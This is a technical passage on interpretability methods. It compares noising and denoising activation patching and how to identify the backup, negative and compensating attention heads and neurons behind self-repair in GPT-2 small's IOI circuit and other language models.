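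Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from ordinary programs with a tool called Tracr, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these models and found that in 99 of them the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on a nonzero interaction.

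The choice of score can also create an interaction. Suppose two components each add 2 logits to the difference between the right and wrong answers, which is zero on the altered prompt. Measured in logits, noising or denoising either component changes the score by 2. If the score is instead the probability of the right answer when there are only two options, noising one component lowers it by 10 percentage points and denoising one raises it by 38, because probabilities flatten out near 100%.

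### What each direction misses on the IOI task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each altered prompt. The table gives the averages, in logits, for eight of these heads.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
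| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but its interaction cancels almost 90% of that effect, and the head ranks only twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by pure effect but 142nd under noising. Noising head 9.6 improves the score, and an OR can't explain this because removing one of its inputs either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged.

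McDougall and colleagues describe two responses in later heads that help explain the low noising scores. When name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Noising a name mover reverses both responses, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Denoising probably avoids most of this compensation because the altered prompt normally contains no "Mary" for later heads to attend to, so nothing offsets what the name mover writes. Pinning the later heads as witnesses also blocks these responses.

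Denoising misses a different group. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that "John" occurs twice: the duplicate token heads, the induction heads, and the previous-token heads that supply the induction heads. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, which is the size of the published circuit. Denoising ranks only one of them in the top 26, head 5.5, in nineteenth place. Denoising restores one head's signal in a run with different names, so the name movers have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy.

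Choosing closer prompts does not solve this. If the altered prompt only swaps the names, the two rankings nearly match, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 under noising. Swapping the names probably changes little of what these heads detect, since the prompt still repeats a name. The two rankings can therefore agree while both miss the same heads.

The sign of a head's interaction is a weaker guide to its role than the OR and AND examples suggest. Heads 3.0 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, but 3.0 helps only in the clean run, while 10.7 does harm in both runs, though somewhat less in the clean one. A negative interaction also doesn't show which other heads respond. Three backup heads with negative interactions have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, which only joint ablations can show.

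The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect.

### The disagreement is in the gap

Under full freezing, a component's direct effect has the same size in both directions. Let $z$ be its output on the clean prompt, $z'$ its output on the altered prompt, $u$ the unembedding direction for the score, and $s$ one fixed scale for both experiments. The component's own contribution to the difference between the prompts is

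$$C = \frac{u \cdot (z - z')}{s}$$

Noising replaces $z$ with $z'$, so its direct effect is $-C$. Denoising does the reverse, so its direct effect is $+C$. Every other term is frozen and cancels, so it doesn't matter which prompt those terms come from.

The total effects are $-N$ for noising and $P$ for denoising. Subtracting the direct effects gives the two gaps:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{noising}} = C - N \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{denoising}} = P - C$$

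Adding them removes $C$:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{noising}} + \text{gap}_{\text{denoising}} = P - N = -INT$$

Since the direct effects match, the entire difference comes from how later components and the final scale respond. In the running example, the gaps are 1.16 and −1.16, so later components offset the same amount of A's contribution when it disappears as when it returns. In the OR model, the gaps are 2 and 0, because B compensates for the loss of A but doesn't counteract its return. In the AND model, the gaps are −2 and 0, and the noising gap is downstream breakage, since B depends on A's signal.

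For head 9.9, the two gaps must add up to 2.281 logits, whatever the head's direct effect is. So the model offsets 2.281 logits more of the head's contribution when noising removes it from the clean run than when denoising adds it to the altered run.

The result holds only if both experiments use the same scale. If each run uses its own scale, and the residual stream's norm is 5% smaller on the altered prompt, the denoising direct effect is about 5% larger than the noising one.

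Freezing only some of the downstream components removes the guarantee that the two directions agree. In the earlier variant of the running example, where M cancels 30% of the part of A + B that exceeds 1, A's effect with B frozen and M free was 1.64 or 1.40, depending on the value at which B was frozen. If the altered prompt changes only A, noising freezes B at the value that gives 1.64, and denoising freezes it at the value that gives 1.40. The two "direct" effects therefore differ, although the total effect is 0.84 in both directions.

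Wang and colleagues froze only attention heads, so their direct effects could have been different if they had denoised instead. A paper that freezes only some components therefore needs to state the patching direction for its direct effects as well as its total effects.

### Reporting both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to use the interaction as a diagnostic. A large interaction is a sign that the component's score depends on the prompts, and that testing components one at a time may miss mechanisms that appear only in combination. They advise against treating the interaction as an error and ranking components by the pure effect alone, since on the IOI task this would bring back the name movers but lose the heads that detect the repeated name.

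They take this view from *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which suggests that such interactions might reflect known biological processes. One of its examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in each group turns female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. A female without males produces no offspring, so her pure effect is zero, but removing her from the group ends reproduction. Head 3.0 is in a similar position on the IOI task.

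Noising is still the better starting point for studying compensation, because it tests how an intact model responds to a loss. Denoising then shows whether that response depends on the clean prompt. A full report gives the direct effect at a stated scale, the total effect in each direction and the interaction, all in logits. It also describes the altered prompts and how much the results vary between prompt pairs. If the interaction is large, single-component scores are a poor basis for discarding any component, and the next step is to ablate several together.

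Adding the second direction takes only one more run per component, because all components share the clean and altered runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising alone takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, and both directions together take 290. The comparison requires resample ablation, because zeros and averages do not come from a particular prompt and so provide no altered run in which to restore the component.

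## Finding and confirming the components that compensate

The gap measures how much the rest of the model makes up for an ablation, but it does not identify the components responsible. Finding them takes five steps:

1. Choose the primary components, meaning those whose loss the model makes up for, and ablate them together. On the IOI task these are the three name movers.
2. For every later component, compute its direct contribution to the score in the clean run and in the ablated run, using the clean scale both times, and subtract.
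3. Rank the components by this change.
4. Ablate the primaries again while holding the top-ranked components at their clean outputs, and measure how much further the score falls.
5. Repeat step 4 with random sets of the same size.

The first three steps need no new runs, because the clean run and the free ablated run already contain every component's output. Each set tested in steps 4 and 5 takes one more run. In the running example, ablating A raises B's contribution by 0.80 and M's by 0.36, so B ranks first.

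### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads without looking for compensation. They knocked out all the name movers at once to check whether they had missed any other heads that do the same job, then repeated their path patching experiment on the altered model. Some S-inhibition heads also had positive effects in the repeated experiment, so they applied their 2% threshold only to heads without another role.

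This rule selects heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect has grown. A head that contributes 3% both before and after the knockout would qualify as a backup.

Wang and colleagues also removed the backups one after another from a model in which only the circuit's heads were active. With the name movers gone, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backups brought it down to 0.81, and no single removal lowered it by more than 0.42. The backups clearly matter once the name movers are missing. But removing a backup also takes away whatever it contributed before the name movers were removed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the backups added in response.

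### Each component's share of the repair

To express a component's response as a share of the total, McDougall and colleagues divide its change by the sum of all the changes:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{a_j' - a_j}{\sum_i (a_i' - a_i)}$$

Here $a_j$ is component $j$'s contribution in the clean run and $a_j'$ is its contribution after the ablation. The sum covers the components downstream of the ablated ones. In the running example, B's share is 0.80/1.16, or 69%, and M's is 31%. The shares depend on which components the sum includes, so if we counted only attention heads, B's share would be 100%.

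McDougall and colleagues applied the formula to the attention heads downstream of the name movers in GPT-2 small. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair. They describe ablating all three name movers in the text, but mention only those in layer 9 in the plot's caption. In either case, head 10.7 can respond only to the layer 9 heads because it runs in parallel with name mover 10.0, but 11.10 can respond to all three.

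They also checked what the negative heads were responding to by replacing only the input these heads receive from the name movers, using activations from prompts with unrelated names. Head 10.7's attention to the correct name then exceeded its attention to the subject by just 0.08, and for 11.10 the difference was 0.0006. The negative heads' preference for the correct name therefore depends almost entirely on the name movers.

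### Why a larger contribution is not proof

Gong and colleagues measured how the contributions shift on their IOI prompts, where removing the name movers lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29.

| Heads | Contribution in the clean run | Contribution after removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
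| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups supply 49% of the heads' response, calculated with the share formula. The other 51% comes from a group that includes the two negative name movers, which is consistent with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to those two.

If the backups could not respond, the model might do less than 1.11 logits worse, because later components may offset part of a backup's larger output, as M does with B's in the running example. Part of the 1.11 may also come from rescaling, since Gong and colleagues divided each run's contributions by that run's own final scale.

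The ranking can also miss a component that the repair depends on. Suppose a head responds to the ablation by directing a backup's attention to "Mary", but does not itself write towards either name. Its direct contribution is zero in both runs, so it does not rank near the top, even though the backup would not respond without it.

### Freezing the candidates

The stronger test is to stop the candidates from responding and see whether the repair disappears. For primary components $S$ and candidates $X$, the loss from freezing is

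$$L(X) = Y(\text{ablate } S) - Y(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } X)$$

where $Y$ is the score and "freeze" means holding $X$ at its clean outputs. Everything else recomputes. If the candidates did not respond to the ablation, their outputs are already at their clean values, and the loss is exactly zero. Ablating the candidates would not be as clean a test, since it can lower the score even if they never responded.

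When Gong and colleagues froze the eight documented backups after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is direct evidence that the backups' response helps the model, but it is only about half the 1.11 increase in their contributions.

For comparison, freezing every later component and the final scale would lower the logit difference by 2.24, which is the name movers' contribution of 2.52 minus the 0.28 drop caused by removing them. Freezing the backups therefore removes about a quarter of the repair. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot contribute to the repair because they don't come after any of the name movers.

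Freezing also identifies a head that only directs another head's attention, because freezing it stops the backup head from responding. Comparing the effect of freezing a component with the change in its own contribution can therefore distinguish components that supply the compensation directly from those that only trigger it. Freezing a triggering component removes much of the compensation, even though the component's own contribution changes little.

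### Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grows

Ranking candidates by direct contribution requires a known answer and a known alternative, such as "Mary" and "John". Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation (CoAx), which needs neither. It ablates each candidate once in the intact model and once with the primaries already removed. It then ranks the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows between the two.

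They measure the size of an effect over the whole vocabulary. If an ablation changes token $t$'s logit by $v_t$, and $p_t$ is that token's probability in the clean run, the size is

$$E(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2 \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t\,v_t$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Raising every logit equally counts as no effect. For a candidate $u$, the CoAx score is

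$$\text{CoAx}(u) = E(\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ after removing } S) - E(\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ in the intact model})$$

A small example shows why the second ablation is necessary. Let the output be $q + (1-q)\,b$, where $b$ is the backup's activation and $q$ is 1 while the primaries work and 0 once they are removed. While $q$ is 1, ablating the backup has no effect on the output and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, just as for a head that is not connected to the output. Ablating the backup changes the output only after the primaries are removed, and this distinguishes it from a disconnected head.

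Scoring the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 forward passes over the prompts, including the two shared reference runs. Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts, but 16 gave almost the same ranking. Scoring all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

CoAx is designed to find backups, and the running example shows what it leaves out. For simplicity, the table uses the squared change in the single logit as the size of the effect.

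| | Drop in the logit from ablating it, with A present | The same drop, with A ablated | Growth of the drop | Growth of its square | Loss from freezing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.56 | +0.47 | 0.56 |
| M | −0.66 | −0.30 | 0.36 | −0.35 | 0.36 |

The growth of the drop matches the loss from freezing because everything in the example is linear. But M compensates by suppressing the answer less, so its effect shrinks. Because CoAx squares effects, it would put M at the bottom of the list, even though M accounts for 0.36 logits of the repair. A search that uses only CoAx can therefore miss negative heads, which accounted for more than a third of the repair measured by McDougall and colleagues. Squaring also removes the sign, so a head that becomes more harmful after the ablation scores as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

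### How well the rankings recover the known backups

Gong and colleagues score each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At each position in the ranked list, the curve plots the share of backups found so far against the share of other heads passed. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

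The table compares the rankings, together with the loss from freezing each ranking's top eight heads.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Documented backups in the top eight | Loss from freezing the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Co-activation with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 |
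| CoAx | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 | Not reported | 1.62 |
| Random heads | about 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The best attribution score from the intact model is AtP*, a gradient-based estimate. CoAx depends on subtracting the intact effect, because ranking heads using only the ablation effect after removal reaches just 0.758. That ranking probably favours heads that are important with or without the name movers. Many of these heads may come before the name movers and so cannot respond to their removal, which would explain why freezing them has almost no effect.

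Only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so even with an area of 0.941, CoAx's ranking is fairly mixed. It puts four of the eight in its top eight and six in its top 20. The change in direct contribution does better, but the comparison favors it because Wang and colleagues chose the documented backups by their direct effects after the same knockout.

To check that the result did not depend on those labels, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing anything. They picked out the five heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of these were documented backups. On this set, CoAx scored 0.983, practically equal to the 0.985 for the change in direct contribution.

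Information from the intact model is also more useful than the 0.665 score indicates. Co-activation, which measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the name movers across prompts, scores 0.93 without any ablation. Attention from the last position to the correct name scores 0.96. Co-activation, like CoAx, requires knowing which heads are the primaries, and the attention measure requires knowing what the primaries do.

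The freezing results rank the methods differently. The top eight heads by change in direct contribution account for 1.62 logits of repair, compared with 0.90 for CoAx's top eight. The best intact-model attribution score finds no documented backups, yet its top eight account for 1.36. Both lists probably score higher than CoAx's because they include negative heads, which suppress the answer when frozen at their clean outputs. The ranking by direct contribution, for example, repeatedly includes head 10.7.

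Gong and colleagues want to recover the backup branch specifically, so they do not treat a larger loss as better. They therefore also removed each selected group together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for CoAx, 1.24 for random heads and 1.33 for the ranking by direct contribution, so CoAx came closest, though not by much. The freezing loss is more relevant for finding whatever compensates, and by that measure the simple ranking by change in direct contribution did better on this task.

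### Does the ranking depend on which heads are removed?

To test whether the same heads respond when any three heads are removed, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how far it shifted the output. With the 16 closest matches as primaries, CoAx's average score for recovering the backups was 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers on the same prompts. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

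The primary set does not have to be complete. Removing just one of the three name movers gave a score of 0.94. Adding heads from outside the circuit lowered the score more, to 0.92 with one extra head and to 0.74 with four. A researcher who is unsure about a head should probably leave it out.

Backup heads also compensate more as more name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed none, one, two and then all three name movers, the average effect of ablating a documented backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 logits. The effect for random heads stayed at about 0.01 or 0.02. Scaling the name movers down in steps of 25% produced a similar gradual rise, so the backups compensate even when the name movers are only partly suppressed.

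### Results beyond the known backups

Only GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues tested CoAx elsewhere without labels. In GPT-2 small, they removed each of four groups of heads on three kinds of prompt, then froze every remaining head individually to measure how much repair it carried. CoAx scores correlated positively with these measurements in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, and only 0.20 even for the name movers. A head's CoAx score therefore poorly predicts how much repair it carries by itself. Some mismatch is expected, since most heads carry almost no repair and their order is mostly noise.

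The other test used eight models from six families, including Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Gong and colleagues removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten other heads, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct tokens. Removing CoAx's ten heads caused a larger drop than removing ten random ones in all eight models, by a factor of 1.9 in Pythia-160M and 22 in Qwen2.5-7B.

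Random heads are easy to beat, however. Removing the model's next-strongest induction heads instead did more damage than removing CoAx's choice in three of the eight models, and AtP* did slightly better than CoAx on average (6.9 times the random drop, compared with 6.7). The test also removes heads instead of freezing them, so it shows that the chosen heads matter when the main ones are missing, but not that they responded to the removal.

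### Three backups whose effect does not grow

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated each documented backup head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them ablated. The table lists how much each ablation lowers the logit difference, so a positive number means the head helps.

| Head | Name movers present | Name movers ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
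| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

Heads 10.1, 9.0 and 10.10 have about the same effect in both conditions. They are three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving most like name movers. Most of the growth comes from head 11.2, which pushes the output towards the subject in the intact model and towards the correct name once the name movers are removed.

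The result for head 9.0 is expected, since its output cannot change. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to the two name movers in layer 9. Head 10.10's effect did grow by 0.050 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated only name mover 9.9, so whether a head acts as a backup can depend on how much of the primary group is missing.

### Do the papers conflict?

The three papers used different ablations and measured different things.

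| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Zero | Output on a matching prompt with three unrelated names |
| Prompts | 15 templates | One template | The templates of Wang and colleagues |
| Other heads when testing a candidate | Frozen | Free | Free |
| Measure | Direct effect after the knockout | Growth in the effect on all logits, squared | Growth in the effect on the logit difference |

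The original labels and the new measurements are compatible. A threshold of 2% is about 0.07 logits, and the effects of heads 10.1 and 10.10 exceed that both with and without the name movers. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a head had a sizeable effect after the knockout. They also froze other heads. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, heads in the next layer can offset a candidate's extra output, so a candidate could write more to the output in the first experiment but show no growth in the second.

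CoAx's ranking is harder to reconcile with the table. It places six of the eight backups in its top 20, so at least one of the three heads whose effect did not grow must be among them. The most likely explanation is the choice of score. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's measured effect lies along the direction that separates the two names. A head's effect on the whole output can therefore grow while its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

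The replacement values may also matter, since zero ablation removes a head's average output. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking and got 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resample ablation, which is reassuring about CoAx. But they took the replacement values from arbitrary positions in the IOI prompts, so their ablation differed from the one Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

There is thus no clear contradiction, but "eight backups" is too simple a description. To test whether the responses of heads 10.1 and 10.10 contribute to the repair, one could ablate the name movers and freeze each of the two heads individually, using a single replacement method and the logit difference as the score. Gong and colleagues froze every head individually but reported only the rank correlations.

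### Interactions between groups

The growth in the table is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a cross-interaction. For two heads or groups $A$ and $B$, it is the damage from ablating both minus the damage from ablating each separately:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

where $D$ is the drop in the score. It is positive if $A$ becomes more helpful, or less harmful, once $B$ is missing. Backups have positive values with the name movers. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the heads that supply its information, the value is negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Each matters less without the other, as one would expect of consecutive steps in a process.

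But a positive value does not show that a head is a backup. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover also have positive values. When S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated, the harm done by head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62 logits. Head 10.7 has less of "Mary" to suppress, but it has not taken over the function of 8.6.

Large groups can interact even more strongly. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A search for heads whose effect grows in absolute size could mistake this harmful effect for compensation.

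The interaction is also symmetric, whereas a component can only compensate for one that runs before it. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions between MLP layer 2 and both MLP layers 1 and 3, and concluded that layer 2 partly compensates for the other two. Ablating layers 1 and 2 together caused a loss of 1.107 logits, compared with 0.374 and 0.517 separately, and layer 2 may well be compensating for layer 1. But layer 2 runs before layer 3, so its output cannot change when layer 3 is ablated. If there is compensation between layers 2 and 3, layer 3 must be compensating for layer 2, which could be tested by freezing layer 3 after ablating layer 2.

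## Telling recruited backups from opposition that was already there

Freezing a later component after an ablation shows whether the component's response helped the model, but not whether the component started supporting the answer or was already opposing it and now opposes it less.

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the second case with a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reads it and adds $-0.7x$. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A backup that writes nothing until the first component is gone can produce exactly the same effects. With $x = 2$:

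| Later component | Its clean contribution | Its contribution after the ablation | Clean output | Direct effect | Total effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

The two toy functions from McGrath and colleagues are the extreme versions, in which the later component offsets the entire loss.

If the second component is an eraser, the intact model gets only 0.6 logits from the pair, and ablating the eraser alone would raise the output to 2.0. If it is a backup, the intact model gets the full 2 logits from the first component, and ablating the backup alone would change nothing.

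### What the later component contributed before the ablation

The simplest way to tell them apart is to look at the later component's direct contribution in the clean run. If it was negative and moves towards zero after the ablation, the component was erasing. If it was near zero and rises, the component is a backup. When a contribution rises from $a$ to $a'$, the rise splits into two parts:

$$a' - a = \big[\min(a',0) - \min(a,0)\big] + \big[\max(a',0) - \max(a,0)\big]$$

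The first bracket is opposition that the ablation released, and the second is new support. In the running example, M's change from −0.66 to −0.30 is all released opposition, and B's change from 0.2 to 1.0 is all new support. If a component goes from −0.4 to 0.3, 0.4 of the change is released opposition and 0.3 is new support.

Gupta and colleagues make a similar division by sorting components into groups. In GPT-2 XL, the heads that suppress the correct name lowered its lead by 0.41 logits in the clean run. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32 logits, while all other heads and MLP layers together added 0.51. Including normalisation, the gap was 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression by these heads can account for at most 0.41 logits, so more than half of the gap must have another source. But the 0.51 is not necessarily new support, because an MLP layer that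 erases less also counts towards it.

The mix of recruited backup and released suppression changes with model size. When Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits, released suppression made up for about 73% of the loss at 410 million parameters and little more than 10% at 12 billion. The smaller model had 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one. The researchers suggest that small models overshoot, favouring the correct name too strongly in the middle layers, and that suppression corrects this. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together across training checkpoints, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

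A negative contribution in the clean run does not prove erasure, because a third, earlier component could drive both the positive and the negative one, as Rushing and Nanda point out. The two would look like a component and its eraser in the clean run, but ablating the positive one would leave the negative one unchanged. To rule this out, researchers have to change what the later component receives from the ablated one. McDougall and colleagues did this for the negative name movers, whose extra attention to the correct name almost vanished when only the name movers' input to them changed. They also found a head in another GPT-2-sized model, Stanford GPT-2 Small E, that opposed the correct name less once earlier name movers were ablated. Unlike the negative name movers, this head attended equally to both names in the clean run, so erasers on the same task can work differently.

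A near-zero contribution in the clean run is even less informative, because only a run with the primary components removed can distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing, as Gong and colleagues showed.

### Erasure neurons

When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, they also checked whether the neurons that repaired the most had been erasing. On each of the tokens with the most repair, they picked the neuron in the last MLP layer whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose the most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering that logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit in the clean run, so someone measuring only the whole layer would have mistaken the reduced erasure for new support.

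The MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens tested, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect.

This is good evidence that erasure neurons exist, but weaker evidence that they explain most repair. Picking the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that start low, so selection probably accounts for some of the negative clean values. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired the most were typically erasers, but in Llama-7B this was true only of the top neuron. The change is also spread across many neurons. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 of 4,096 neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of the layer's total absolute change.

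### Why one ablation is not enough

An ablation compares two states, with the component and without it, so it cannot show what happens in between. Suppose an early component normally contributes 2 logits. The table shows what each of three possible later components would contribute as the early one weakens.

| Later component | Early component at full strength | At half strength | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
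| Eraser | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradual backup | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three rise by 2 when the early component is removed, so they produce the same gap. The researcher can identify the switch, which is the self-repair function of McGrath and colleagues, from the half-strength run. It overcorrects at half strength because the early component still contributes 1 and the later one already contributes 2. The eraser and the gradual backup both rise by 1 at each step, so the researcher needs their clean values to tell them apart.

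Early results suggested that real components respond gradually. The backup name movers became steadily more important as Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down. Rushing and Nanda tried the reverse in GPT-2 medium, adding head 21.1's own output to the input it reads. The head then contributed less, in proportion to how many times they added its output (one, three or five).

### The dose experiment

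Ahmad and colleagues turned this into a systematic test. They prompted the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to label short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it labeled both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

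In each model they found one or two core neurons that account for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They then made the same change in steps, using the dose scale on which 1 leaves the neurons unchanged and −1 is the complete swap. Doses below −1, down to −7, push the neurons past their values from the partner statement.

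At every dose they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run with the same dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. They fitted a straight line to the results:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, $E$ is the unit's contribution, and $\text{own}$ is its contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. They call the unit a counterweight if the slope $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal fades, and a relay if the slope is positive, meaning it contributes less.

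A Mistral neuron that promotes the word "false" is a typical counterweight. On true statements, its line has an intercept and a slope of −0.40 each, so it predicts a contribution of −0.80 in the clean run and zero after the complete swap. The measured values were −0.77 and +0.02. Beyond the complete swap, the neuron supported the right answer.

Of the 81 units tested, 52 offset the change and are called counterweights, while 16 reinforced it and are called relays. All 68 have slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where they explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The same units also responded in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create the response.

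### How good the line is

The new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so almost any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had a sixth of the line's squared error, so the straight line is an approximation. It is still useful, because the curvature is small and including it hardly changes the slopes. The 68 units are those with reliable slopes, but for a few of them the line explains little of the variation.

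Outside the range from 1 to −1, the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside that range. On the IOI task, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 fell outside it for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. The line therefore may not describe the experiments in which researchers first saw self-repair.

Another reason for caution is that Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines against averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly on every pair, but at a different dose each time, its average contribution would still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require looking at the response pair by pair.

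### Whether the opposition was already there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that is already active in the clean model. In one sense this must be true, because the fixed weights determine in advance how each component will respond to an ablation, even if the component switches on only after the ablation. The claim is informative only if the compensating units were already working against the answer before the ablation, and a negative slope doesn't show that they were.

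In the running example, B follows the rule $B = 1 - 0.4A$. It contributes +0.2 in the clean run, so it is not opposing the answer, although A reduces its contribution. B would still count as a counterweight, because its contribution rises in a straight line as A weakens.

Some real units are like this. Adding the intercept and slope of a unit's fitted line gives its predicted contribution in the clean run. This sum is clearly positive for at least six of the 52 counterweights, and about +0.2 for two of them, both in Mistral. But for most of the larger counterweights it is negative, as the claim requires.

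The IOI results fit the claim less well. Ahmad and colleagues altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together on 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the line, all with negative slopes. The last column gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurement of each head's effect on the logit difference when the name movers are intact. A positive number means the head helps.

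| Head | Role | Slope | Effect with the name movers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.249 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | −0.359 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | +0.052 |
| 11.6 | Outside the original list of backups | −0.058 | Not reported |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | +0.378 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | +0.045 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | +0.113 |

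The two studies used different replacement prompts, so only the signs in the last column can usefully be compared with the claim. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 oppose the correct name in the intact model. The other four heads with a reported effect, including name mover 10.0, support it. Those four contribute more when the earlier name movers weaken, but "release of opposition" doesn't describe that well. The claim does fit the largest single response on this task, because head 10.7, which has by far the strongest slope, opposes the correct name.

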